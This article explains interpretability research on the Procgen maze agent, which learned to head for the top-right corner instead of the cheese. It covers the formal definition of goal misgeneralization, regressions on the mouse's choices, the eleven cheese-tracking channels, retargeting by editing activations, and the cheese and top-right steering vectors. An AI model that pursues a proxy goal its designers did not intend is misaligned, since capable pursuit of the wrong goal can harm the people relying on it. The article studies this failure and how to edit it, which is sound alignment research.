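# Interpreting the Procgen maze agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese

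## The maze agent, the open problem, and when the agent chooses the cheese

The Procgen maze agent is a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze. Its developers rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese, but in the training mazes they put the cheese only near the top-right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse often heads for that corner instead of the cheese. The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with randomly generated levels, so an agent has to learn to play rather than memorize a few layouts.

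The agent is a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. When the cheese moves, the mouse still navigates the maze competently, but to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, including the maze, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that it may be worse than ordinary failure because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea for the task came from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 suggested a navigation task in which an agent could mistake the usual location of the goal for the goal itself.

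### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues also offered a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent has taken. On the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function R, a rule that assigns a score to outcomes. On the second, it is a mere "device" d, a fixed rule from observations to moves that aims at nothing. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all candidates with prior weights η:

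p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it scores badly in the new environment but still moves as if it has a goal, meaning that its reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. The test worked well in a 20×20 grid without the complications of Procgen. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

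The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues did not attempt it for the maze, where they based the label on watching the mouse. They acknowledged that other goals might explain the same behavior, but said that one plausible unintended goal was enough for their purposes.

### How Langosco and colleagues trained it

The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts its network to get more reward. The reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), lets the network play for a while, then makes moves that turned out better than expected more likely and moves that turned out worse less likely. It also limits how much any one update can change the network's behavior. A reward loses 0.1%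 of its value for every step it takes to reach, so shorter routes are slightly better.

Each of the fifteen maze networks trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million time steps. For the nth network, with n from 1 to 15, the cheese was on a random free square among the top-right n×n squares of the maze.

When the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, the trained agent ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward. Somewhat to their surprise, the agents still treated the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large, although they reached the cheese more often as the region grew.

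*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of the n = 5 network, whose training region is the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with solid wall filling the rest of a 25×25 grid. The training region covers the whole of the smallest mazes, so the cheese was sometimes at the left or bottom edge during training, but only in these small mazes. No maze contains loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

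### The network

The agent is a policy network that takes in an image of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. The program then picks the mouse's next move at random according to those probabilities. The image is 64×64 pixels, in color, and shows the whole maze. The network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so it computes each set of probabilities from the current image alone, in a single run called a forward pass.

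The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a grid and computes how well each filter's pattern matches the grid at each position. The results are activations, which are the numbers a network computes during a forward pass. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze image.

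The 15 layers form three blocks of five, a design called IMPALA. Each block begins with a convolution, then a pooling step that shrinks the grid by keeping the largest value in each small neighborhood. Two residual blocks follow, each of which applies two more convolutions and adds the result to its own input, so the input can pass through unchanged if the convolutions add nothing. Partway through the second block, the 64×64 picture has become 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues found the eleven cheese-tracking channels, whose high activations follow the cheese's location, among these 128.

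After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list, and a fully connected layer, in which every output can draw on every input, combines them. Each earlier layer moves information only a short distance across the image. The network ends in two sets of outputs. The first is the critic's estimate of future reward, which PPO uses to calculate whether a move turned out better than expected. The second determines the move and has 15 outputs, although the mouse has only five actions (up, down, left, right and staying put), because Langosco and colleagues used the same architecture for all their Procgen games. In the maze, three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down and the other seven do nothing. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that produce it.

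### Nanda's problem 8.5

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. In December 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 concrete open problems in the field. Problem 8.5, in the installment on reinforcement learning (*200 COP in MI*), is to interpret one of the examples in two goal misgeneralization papers. Nanda asks, "can you concretely figure out what's going on?" The papers are the one by Langosco and colleagues and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

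So the problem does not mention the maze. Any example from either paper would do, and Nanda suggests other starting points in problems 8.6 and 8.7. The first is a pair of gridworlds from Shah and colleagues, played by tiny networks. The second is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent generally ran past it to the end, and Shah and colleagues reproduced the result.

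Nanda rated problem 8.5 between B and C, on a scale from A (for beginners) to D. He called these ratings "pretty rough" and expected a B in reinforcement learning to be harder than a B elsewhere. The maze agent suits some of his advice to newcomers, such as choosing a task with a few discrete actions in which only the present state matters. It fits less well with his advice to use the smallest model that works. He also suspected, without much confidence, that convolutional networks like the agent's would be harder to interpret than small transformers, the architecture behind language models.

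Nanda's most useful suggestion for the maze is to think of a network as having three parts. "Sensory neurons" turn raw input into features, such as pixels into the position of a ball. A middle part analyzes those features and determines what to do. "Motor neurons" convert the result into actions. For the maze agent, the sensory part would have to locate the cheese, the walls and the mouse, the analysis would have to weigh the cheese against the corner, and the motor part would have to turn the result into a step left or up. Nanda warned that the parts need not correspond to layers, since one layer may finish some sensory work and begin the analysis.

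It is hard to establish whether anyone has formally recorded the maze study as an answer to problem 8.5. Volunteers keep a *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* with a column for completed work, partly to stop people from duplicating each other's efforts, according to its announcement. In a later, searchable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, problem 8.5 has a C rating and no note about the maze. This is weak evidence either way, because entries appear only when someone submits them. The connection in substance between the study and the problem is much clearer. Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project and writes online as TurnTrout, wrote that his team had set out to do mechanistic interpretability on one of the goal misgeneralization agents, which is very nearly the wording of the problem. Mini and colleagues thank Nanda for feedback on their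 original proposal, though they do not cite his list.

### Where the mouse ends up

Before examining the network's internals, one needs to know what behavior to explain. In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse will reach it whichever of the two attracts it. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split.

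They randomly drew 10,000 maze seeds (numbers from which Procgen generates levels) and let the agent play each maze once. They discarded the mazes without a decision square. They also discarded those with the cheese inside the training region, to test behavior in unfamiliar conditions. This left 5,239 runs, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

That figure doesn't fit the simple story of an agent that pursues the corner and ignores the cheese. If anything, it understates how often the mouse succeeds over all mazes, because the discarded ones include those where the cheese lay on the way to the corner. The formal definition also requires low reward in the new environment, and an agent that reaches the cheese in seven hard mazes out of ten meets that requirement at most partly. The simple story better fits the networks with the smallest training regions (n = 1 and n = 2), which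 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares at all.

In some mazes, the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In one that Mini and colleagues plot, the unmodified agent never gets to the top right and settles towards the bottom right. "Cheese or corner" is a convenient description of the choice at a decision square, but the mouse may stop elsewhere.

### Predicting the choice from three distances

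Mini and colleagues tested 11 features that might distinguish the mazes in which the mouse gets the cheese. Ten came from five distances, each measured both in a straight line and in steps along the path: from the cheese to the decision square, and from each of those to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the grid.

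They used these features in logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. The regressions also penalize large weights, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They fitted each regression on 80% of the runs and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, repeating this with different random splits.

Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six of the features each did better than that on their own, and the best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, at 77.5%. All six had negative coefficients, so the agent reached the cheese less often when these distances were greater. The distance from the decision square to the corner, however measured, scored slightly below the constant guess when used alone.

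From the six, Mini and colleagues kept three, and with these the regression predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly. With p for the probability of reaching the cheese, it reads

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405 A − 0.577 B − 0.516 C

where A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, B the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and C the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three coefficients are negative. Cheese attracts the mouse more when it is near the fork in the path, and also when it is near the corner, even though reaching it means turning off the path to the corner.

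Predicting from the three distances thus makes a little over a third fewer errors than the constant guess, but it still gets about one outcome in six wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable. The program draws each move at random and each maze was played only once, so even predictions based on a perfect account of the network would sometimes be wrong.

### Does it matter how near the cheese looks?

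Mini and colleagues found that C, a straight-line distance, helped to predict the outcome even with B in the regression. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese "perceptually" activates the agent's pursuit of it. This is striking because an agent that simply maximized its discounted reward would have no use for straight-line distance. It would value cheese t steps away at 10 × 0.999^t, where t counts steps along the path around the walls. If this conclusion is right, the agent is drawn more to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away across the maze.

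Their regressions give this only modest support:

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 82.4% |
| A and B (without straight-line distance to the cheese) | 81.7% |
| A and C (without steps to the cheese) | 81.9% |
| B and C (without the cheese's distance from the corner) | 75.9% |
| A alone | 77.3% |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |

Dropping C lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven runs in a test set of roughly a thousand. Dropping B lowers it even less. Dropping both lowers it by five points, so distance from the fork to the cheese matters in some form, but the regression gives little evidence of which form. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping C did not lower accuracy.

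B and C are nearly the same in most mazes, with a correlation of 0.886. A regression on such closely correlated features can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit, and even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading. The variance inflation factor measures how much the overlap between features increases the uncertainty of a coefficient, and statisticians usually treat values above 4 as a warning. The correlation between B and C alone gives 1 / (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65. The problem was far worse among the full six features, with factors near 108 for the cheese's straight-line distances to the corner square and to the 5×5 region.

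Mini and colleagues answered this worry by relying only on the signs of the coefficients, not their sizes. They refitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the coefficients of A, B and C kept the same sign every time. Those signs also held when they regressed on 200 random subsets of the six features, and the team reports that its conclusions held on the second batch of runs. (One of the paper's tables prints the coefficient of C in the six-feature regression as positive, which contradicts the text, probably because a minus sign was lost.) The stable signs are reasonable evidence for the directions of the three effects. They are weaker evidence that B and C are separate influences, because a feature that has no influence of its own can also keep a stable sign if it is correlated with one that does.

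The other networks are a harder test, and C's effect is not consistent across them. Mini and colleagues ran the three-feature regression on the networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients of A and B were negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient of C was exactly zero for n = 3, 11 and 12, positive (0.150) for n = 14, and within 0.05 of zero for two more. Some scatter is expected with so few mazes per network, but the coefficients of A and B kept the same sign in the same small samples.

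Editing mazes by hand gives more direct evidence, at least for path length. Mini and colleagues lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while holding both straight-line distances fixed, and the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. The edit changed the probabilities at the decision square itself, so the effect of B isn't just due to a longer path giving the random draws more chances to take the mouse off course before it arrives.

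Comparable edits for C are harder to make because they must bring the cheese closer in a straight line without changing the number of steps or the cheese's distance from the corner. The team's few attempts gave mixed results. For this agent, the effects of path length and of the cheese's closeness to the corner are well supported, while the effect of straight-line closeness to the cheese is plausible but not established. In their appendix, Mini and colleagues express "strong confidence" in the effect of path length and are "more cautious" about straight-line distance, but they present the straight-line effect without that caution in the main text.

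## How the network represents the cheese's location

To turn towards the cheese at a fork, the agent has to work out from the current image where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues looked for this information in the 128 channels of 16×16 activations about halfway through the network, at the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block.

Information has not traveled far across the image by this point. Cheese in the top-left corner can affect just 25 of the 256 activations in each channel, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100. An activation in one part of the grid therefore mostly reflects the same part of the maze. The match is not exact because 16 activations span 25 maze squares in each direction, so each activation covers about a square and a half.

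### Eleven channels picked by eye

The search started from the cheese vector, which is the activations with the cheese present minus the activations for the same maze without it. Peli Grietzer, one of the study's lead authors, went through the channels that this difference affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the agent's pursuit of the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he saw no other change in its behavior.

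Turner had built a tool that displayed the activations while a user edited the maze, so he and Grietzer could move the cheese and see how the activations changed. In eleven of the 128 channels, a patch of high activations followed the cheese. These cheese-tracking channels are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

The two researchers chose the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye, without a numerical threshold. This method finds channels that look like a map with the cheese marked on it, but it would miss less visible signals, such as small differences spread over many channels, so other channels may also track the cheese. A channel can also track the cheese without having much influence on the mouse's next move. To find out whether these channels influence the mouse, the team had to change them and see what it did.

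### Replacing the activations with those from another maze

Mini and colleagues started from a strict hypothesis: the eleven channels affect behavior only through the cheese's position in the image. If so, the rest of the maze could be completely different and the channels would still do the same job. They tested this by resampling, which replaces chosen activations with those the network computes for another maze. It works as follows:

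1. Take a maze, A, and generate a second maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on maze B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on maze A. When the forward pass reaches the layer in question, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values and leave the other 117 alone.
4. Let the forward pass finish, and compare the move probabilities with those the network normally gives for maze A.

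If the hypothesis is correct, nothing should change. The team then repeated the procedure with the cheese in a different location in maze B. This time, the mouse in maze A should act as if its own cheese had moved to that new location.

This is largely what happened in the mazes they plotted. When the stored activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse headed for that spot, although maze A had no cheese there. When they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored both the real cheese and the location implied by the activations, and went to the top right. That also fits the hypothesis, because the agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner.

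Mini and colleagues checked whether resampling the channels' activations from another maze changed the most probable move at the decision squares of 200 mazes. It did in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location and that later layers use it.

The 40% should be compared with a maximum below 100%, because moving the cheese does not always call for a different move at the fork. The new location may be down the same branch as the old one, or the mouse may already have been heading for the corner and have no reason to change course for distant cheese.

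### What else the channels carry

If the strict hypothesis were true, the 11% would be zero. Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's location. The walls are one candidate. Another is the mouse's position, since the procedure uses the same stored activations wherever the mouse stands in maze A. Some of the 11% may also come from near-ties, where two moves had almost equal probabilities and a tiny disturbance reversed their order. A control with eleven other channels would show how often that happens, but the team reported none for this measure.

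They did run one for a different measure, the average change in move probabilities over every free square of a maze. The first two rows of the table cover 30 mazes. The last two rows come from a smaller comparison in Mini and colleagues' online post about the project, published earlier in 2023 than the paper.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
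| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone (not cheese-tracking) | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location makes a difference when the cheese-tracking channels are resampled and almost none when the others are, as the hypothesis predicts. But the first row fits the hypothesis less well. Even with the cheese in the same place, resampling the eleven cheese-tracking channels produces 70% of the change that it produces with the cheese in a random place. It also changes the agent's behavior more than resampling eleven random channels, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

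These numbers were weaker than Turner would have expected if the hypothesis were right. The team thought they had probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves, so any disturbance to those channels would have a larger effect. The comparison of channels 55 and 52 supports this, though it is only one pair. Selecting influential channels would explain why the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect than random ones, but not why they have any effect when the cheese stays put. They must therefore carry some other information that the later layers use.

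As a commenter on the post pointed out, averaging over all squares can also hide an important change among many trivial ones. The shape of the mazes makes this worse. In a maze without loops, the routes to the cheese and to the corner begin with different moves only from squares between the two, so even a perfect change of target would leave the mouse's moves unchanged at most squares in many mazes. The commenter suggested measuring instead where the mouse would spend its time in the long run, which the full set of move probabilities determines. The count at decision squares is a simpler remedy, and it gives the clearer result. Overall, the eleven channels mainly carry the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

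### Retargeting the mouse with a single activation

Resampling uses activations that the network itself produced. Turner suspected that he could also write activations by hand, and that moving the high activations in channel 55 would change where the mouse went. Editing activations so that the agent heads for a square chosen by the experimenter is called retargeting.

In the simplest version of the intervention, Mini and colleagues changed only one of 32,768 activations. They picked a square in the maze, set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55's grid to +5.5, and let the forward pass finish. They did this at every step the mouse took. In many mazes, the mouse walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

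The edit leaves the other ten channels marking the real cheese, yet the mouse still finds its way through the maze. Contradictory cheese locations in different channels might have ruined its navigation if, for instance, the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was.

The value of +5.5 is far outside channel 55's normal range, roughly nine times its usual activation of about 0.6 at the cheese. The team chose it by trying different values on a single maze. An activation that large could affect later layers in ways that normal activations do not, so retargeting alone would be weak evidence about what the network ordinarily does. Retargeting is much more convincing together with resampling, which uses values from real mazes.

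The team also tried to find out which of channel 55's activations influence where the mouse goes. Away from the cheese, the activations are slightly negative, usually around −0.2, with no obvious pattern. The next residual block begins by setting negative values to zero, so they cannot affect its two convolutions. But the block then adds the convolutions' output to its unmodified input, so the negative values can still reach the third IMPALA block. To test whether they matter, the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except for a value of +5.6 at the target. Retargeting worked about as well as before, and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the positive activations there. So the channel's influence on the mouse seems to come mostly from its positive activations.

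Finally, Mini and colleagues edited all eleven channels at once, setting one activation in each to +1.0. This worked somewhat better than the much larger edit to channel 55 alone.

### Normalized path probability

To measure how well retargeting works, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target. If s₀ is the starting square, s_t the target t steps away, and π(a_i | s_i) the probability that the agent makes the correct move a_i from square s_i, then

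P_path(s_t) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

Suppose the target is four steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product, about 0.26, is the chance that the mouse gets there without a wrong move. The normalized path probability is the fourth root of this product, about 0.71. Taking the root makes near and distant targets comparable, because a mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.71 at every step scores 0.71 however long the path is.

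The team removed the cheese from 100 mazes and made every free square the target in turn. In the 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These numbers lack a baseline. The unedited agent also has some probability of walking to each square, and a high one for squares on its usual route to the corner, so part of the 0.647 would be there without any edit. Mini and colleagues do not give the unedited average for 13×13 mazes. They show the unedited probabilities only as a heatmap and, for an edit to seven of the eleven channels, as a plot of the ratio between edited and unedited values. The ratio is above 1 at every distance from the usual route, so retargeting helps on average, but it is unclear how much of the 0.647 and 0.695 comes from the edits.

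The numbers can also seem more impressive than they are. A mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.695 at each of 20 steps has a chance of about 0.0007 of making all 20 in a row. At 0.647, the chance is about 0.00016. In practice, the mouse is more likely than this to arrive, because it can turn back after a wrong step, and the measure counts only walks with no wrong steps.

A more serious problem is that averaging over steps can hide a fork where the mouse usually goes wrong. On a 20-step path, for example, the mouse might make 19 moves correctly with probability 0.99 each, but take the turn towards the target with probability only 0.01. The normalized path probability would be about 0.79, well above the averages for the edited agent, yet the mouse would take the direct route less than once in a hundred tries. Since retargeting is supposed to change what the mouse does at forks,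 the share of runs in which it reaches the target would have been a useful second measure.

### Where retargeting fails

Retargeting works best near the path from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. With the edit to seven channels, the average normalized path probability falls from about 0.9 for squares on that path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. Further out it levels off at around 0.2, which is what a mouse choosing among its five actions at random would score. In these cases the mouse usually goes to the top right, as it would without the edit, rather than moving at random. In some mazes the edit to channel 55 does not change the mouse's most probable path.

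A reader of the post asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes by editing about eleven activations. Without running an experiment, a team member guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. In the paper, the average probability of successful retargeting falls as the mazes grow, contrary to an early impression that larger mazes might be easier to retarget.

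Some of these failures are to be expected if the edit works by imitating cheese. The agent often ignores real cheese far from the corner, so it should often ignore imitation cheese there too. To check how much this explains, Mini and colleagues put real cheese on each target square and left the network unedited. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of their edits did, so they inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that do not depend on the eleven channels.

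It is reasonable to infer that the team missed some channels, particularly as it had picked them by eye, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this. Real cheese produces a patch of activations in each channel, with its own shape and strength, and the edits replace this with a single number. Part of the difference in attraction may therefore come from imitating those patches poorly, not from missing channels. A cleaner test would take the eleven channels' activations from the same maze with real cheese on the target square and insert them into a run without cheese. If the mouse was still less attracted than it is to real cheese, the missing influence would have to come from the other 117 channels.

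### Belief or motivation?

In their post, the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why they did not simply call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's model of the cheese's location, and that channel 55 changes in this way. The channel would then belong to the sensory part of Nanda's three parts of a network, and whatever makes the agent want cheese would come later.

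Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as one way of changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some place in the maze, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Channel 55 is part of the motivation because it is part of that computation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that do not look like motivation on their own, and that people would find this strange the first few times they saw it.

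The commenter accepted that motivation is made of simpler operations and that editing a belief can redirect the mouse, but objected that a more intelligent agent makes complicated plans, and that there may be no reliable way to get it to "pet all the cats in the environment" by changing its beliefs. The commenter would want to edit its values instead, if it has a distinct part that contains them. Turner agreed, saying that he was mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured and did not think it practical to control a much more capable system by redirecting it internally.

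So far this is mostly a disagreement about words, and retargeting cannot settle it, because the mouse would head for the new location whether the edit gave it a false belief about where the cheese is or redirected its motivation. Grietzer's earlier experiment of setting channel 55 to zero is ambiguous in the same way. If the mouse pursues the cheese less, it might want the cheese less or have a weaker signal of where it is.

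In his reply to the commenter, Grietzer argued that channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location but seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. If the channels were copies of a single belief, editing any of them should have much the same effect. Editing channel 88 has an effect very similar to editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, and also found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

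This is evidence that the eleven channels are not interchangeable copies, but it doesn't show that they are eleven pieces of motivation. A belief could also be divided up, with different channels covering different parts of the maze. Deciding between these readings would require tracing the channels' output through the rest of the network, and the team wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how later layers used any of the channels. Those layers have to turn the cheese's location into a direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a later channel that tracks one direction. When the sum of its activations is high in mazes like those used in training, the cheese is almost always up.

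## Steering the agent by adding and subtracting activations

In retargeting, the experimenter sets a few activations by hand. Mini and colleagues also edited all 32,768 activations in the layer at once, using values computed from the network's own activations. They ran the network on two nearly identical mazes, took the difference between the two sets of activations, and added it to or subtracted it from the layer's activations while the mouse played. They computed one such difference for the cheese and another for the top-right corner.

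### The cheese vector

The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried. Write h(m, c, s) for the layer's activations when maze m has its cheese at c and the mouse stands on square s, with ∅ for no cheese and s₀ for the starting square. Then

v_cheese = h(m, c, s₀) − h(m, ∅, s₀)

and at every step the team replaces the normal activations with

h′(m, c, s) = h(m, c, s) + α v_cheese

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried other values and found no appreciable improvement.

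They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary network that has only two activations at this layer. With cheese in the maze the activations are (1, 3), and without it they are (0, 2), so the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse is in the top-right corner, where the activations would normally be (0, 0), subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1), and the forward pass continues with those values.

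On the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the network would have without the cheese. Elsewhere it may not, because the team computes the vector once, with the mouse at the start, and then uses it all over the maze. The imaginary network would not necessarily compute (−1, −1) in the corner if the cheese were gone.

In the real network, subtracting activations and deleting the cheese differ less than the example suggests. Each activation halfway through the network depends on only part of the image. If that part contains neither the starting square nor the mouse's current square, the cheese changes the activation by the same amount whether the mouse is at the start or at its current position, and subtraction cancels the change exactly. The two methods can therefore differ only at activations that the cheese affects and that also depend on at least one of those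 squares, so they are equivalent when both squares are far from the cheese.

### What happened in 100 mazes

The team measured the probability that the agent, standing on the decision square, would step towards the cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose in only a few mazes, by at most 0.005. The edit redirected the agent to the other branch. Steps towards the top right became much more likely, while the probability of any other move, such as staying put or turning back, hardly changed.

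To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect as subtracting the cheese vector, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the layer's activations. The mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent, with no clear route. The team shows this for only one maze, but the difference between the two effects is large.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. The team had first thought of the vector as a general motivation to get cheese, so adding it should have made the agent pursue the cheese more. In half the mazes, the agent already headed for the cheese with a probability of 0.81 or more, which left little room for an increase. That explains only part of the failure, because the probability had room to rise in the other half.

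Subtracting the vector also works on other networks. Turner had avoided looking at their results, and gave an 80% chance that the technique would visibly work on at least 7 of the other 14. It worked on all of them except the n = 1 network, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so has no pursuit to remove, though the n = 2 network seeks cheese so rarely that its result is ambiguous. Adding the vector does not fail on every network. It made the n = 6 network pursue the cheese more in the first maze the team looked at (seed 0).

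### Does subtraction blind the agent?

Grietzer proposed a different explanation, that the cheese vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. Subtracting the vector would signal that there is no cheese there. Adding it would signal that there definitely is, which is redundant if the network has already detected the cheese.

If this is right, a vector from one maze should work in any other maze with the cheese in the same place, even if the walls differ. The vector from seed 0 did work in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. It had no effect in seed 3. The team found that a vector generally worked in a new maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position, both horizontally and vertically. That tolerance fits the layer's coarse resolution, at which two maze squares span little more than one activation. The limited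 range is hard to reconcile with a general motivation, which should work wherever the cheese is.

Grietzer's explanation also predicts that subtracting the vector in a maze with cheese should make the mouse behave just like an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. In seeds 0 and 12 their behavior was practically identical at every square, but in seed 7 it was not. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is "an important approximation" to what the vector does but not a complete description, and that the exceptions are few, though they give no count.

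The matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the arithmetic guarantees a match wherever the mouse and the start are both far enough from the cheese. Seed 7 is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because a mismatch there might mean that the vector does something besides hiding the cheese, or only that a vector computed at the start is slightly wrong when the mouse is near the cheese. Plotting the size of the mismatch against the mouse's distance from the cheese, over many mazes, would help distinguish these two explanations.

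A commenter on the team's post gave a simple argument that subtracting the cheese vector blinds the agent to the cheese. Subtracting it from the pixels of the input image would erase the cheese, and the same should hold in later layers as long as the network is mostly decoding the image. The layer where this stops working would be roughly where planning starts. Testing each layer would be a useful way to find that boundary, but the team recorded little about such tests. Turner chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one that looked interesting. He later recalled that it was the only one that gave good results, but said he had not checked recently. That is puzzling because each activation in an earlier layer depends on a smaller part of the image, so subtracting the vector at the output of an earlier block should come closer to deleting the cheese.

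The best available explanation of the cheese vector is still that subtracting it blinds the agent to the cheese. This explains why the vector transfers locally but not generally, and most of why adding it fails. It also makes the vector less remarkable as a way of changing an agent's goals, since an agent that cannot detect the cheese will ignore it whatever its goals are.

### The top-right vector

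A teammate then challenged Turner, arguing that if adding and subtracting activations was a good way to change behavior, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner had looked for others in January 2023 and failed. This time he gave himself a day to find one. He thought for five minutes and gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

The idea came from Grietzer, who had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze has a path that reaches the extreme corner of the grid. In many mazes the highest reachable square on the right falls short of it. So Turner edited a maze m to open such a path, calling the result m⁺ here, and took

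v_top-right = h(m⁺, c, s₀) − h(m, c, s₀)

with the cheese and the mouse in the same places both times. An isolated empty square in the corner is not enough; the mouse has to be able to get there. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the mazes in the opposite order and removes the cheese from one of them, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post both describe the version above.)

Adding this vector in 100 mazes made the agent more likely to turn towards the top right at decision squares. In some mazes where it normally settles in a dead end, it went all the way to the corner. Its behavior usually changed less in small mazes, and in one of them it didn't change at all. In seed 0, adding half the vector had a minor effect, while adding the whole vector had a strong one. The agent still behaved fairly sensibly at ten times the vector, but at twenty times it tended to go down or left.

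Subtracting the top-right vector had little effect on how likely the mouse was to go to the corner, and Turner wrote that he didn't know why.

Like the cheese vector, the top-right vector can transfer to other mazes, but not always with the same result. The vector from seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, it seemed to push the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. The vector from seed 1, a small maze, drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger one. That would make sense if the vector marks a position in the image, because a small maze is padded with solid wall, which puts its corner well inside the image.

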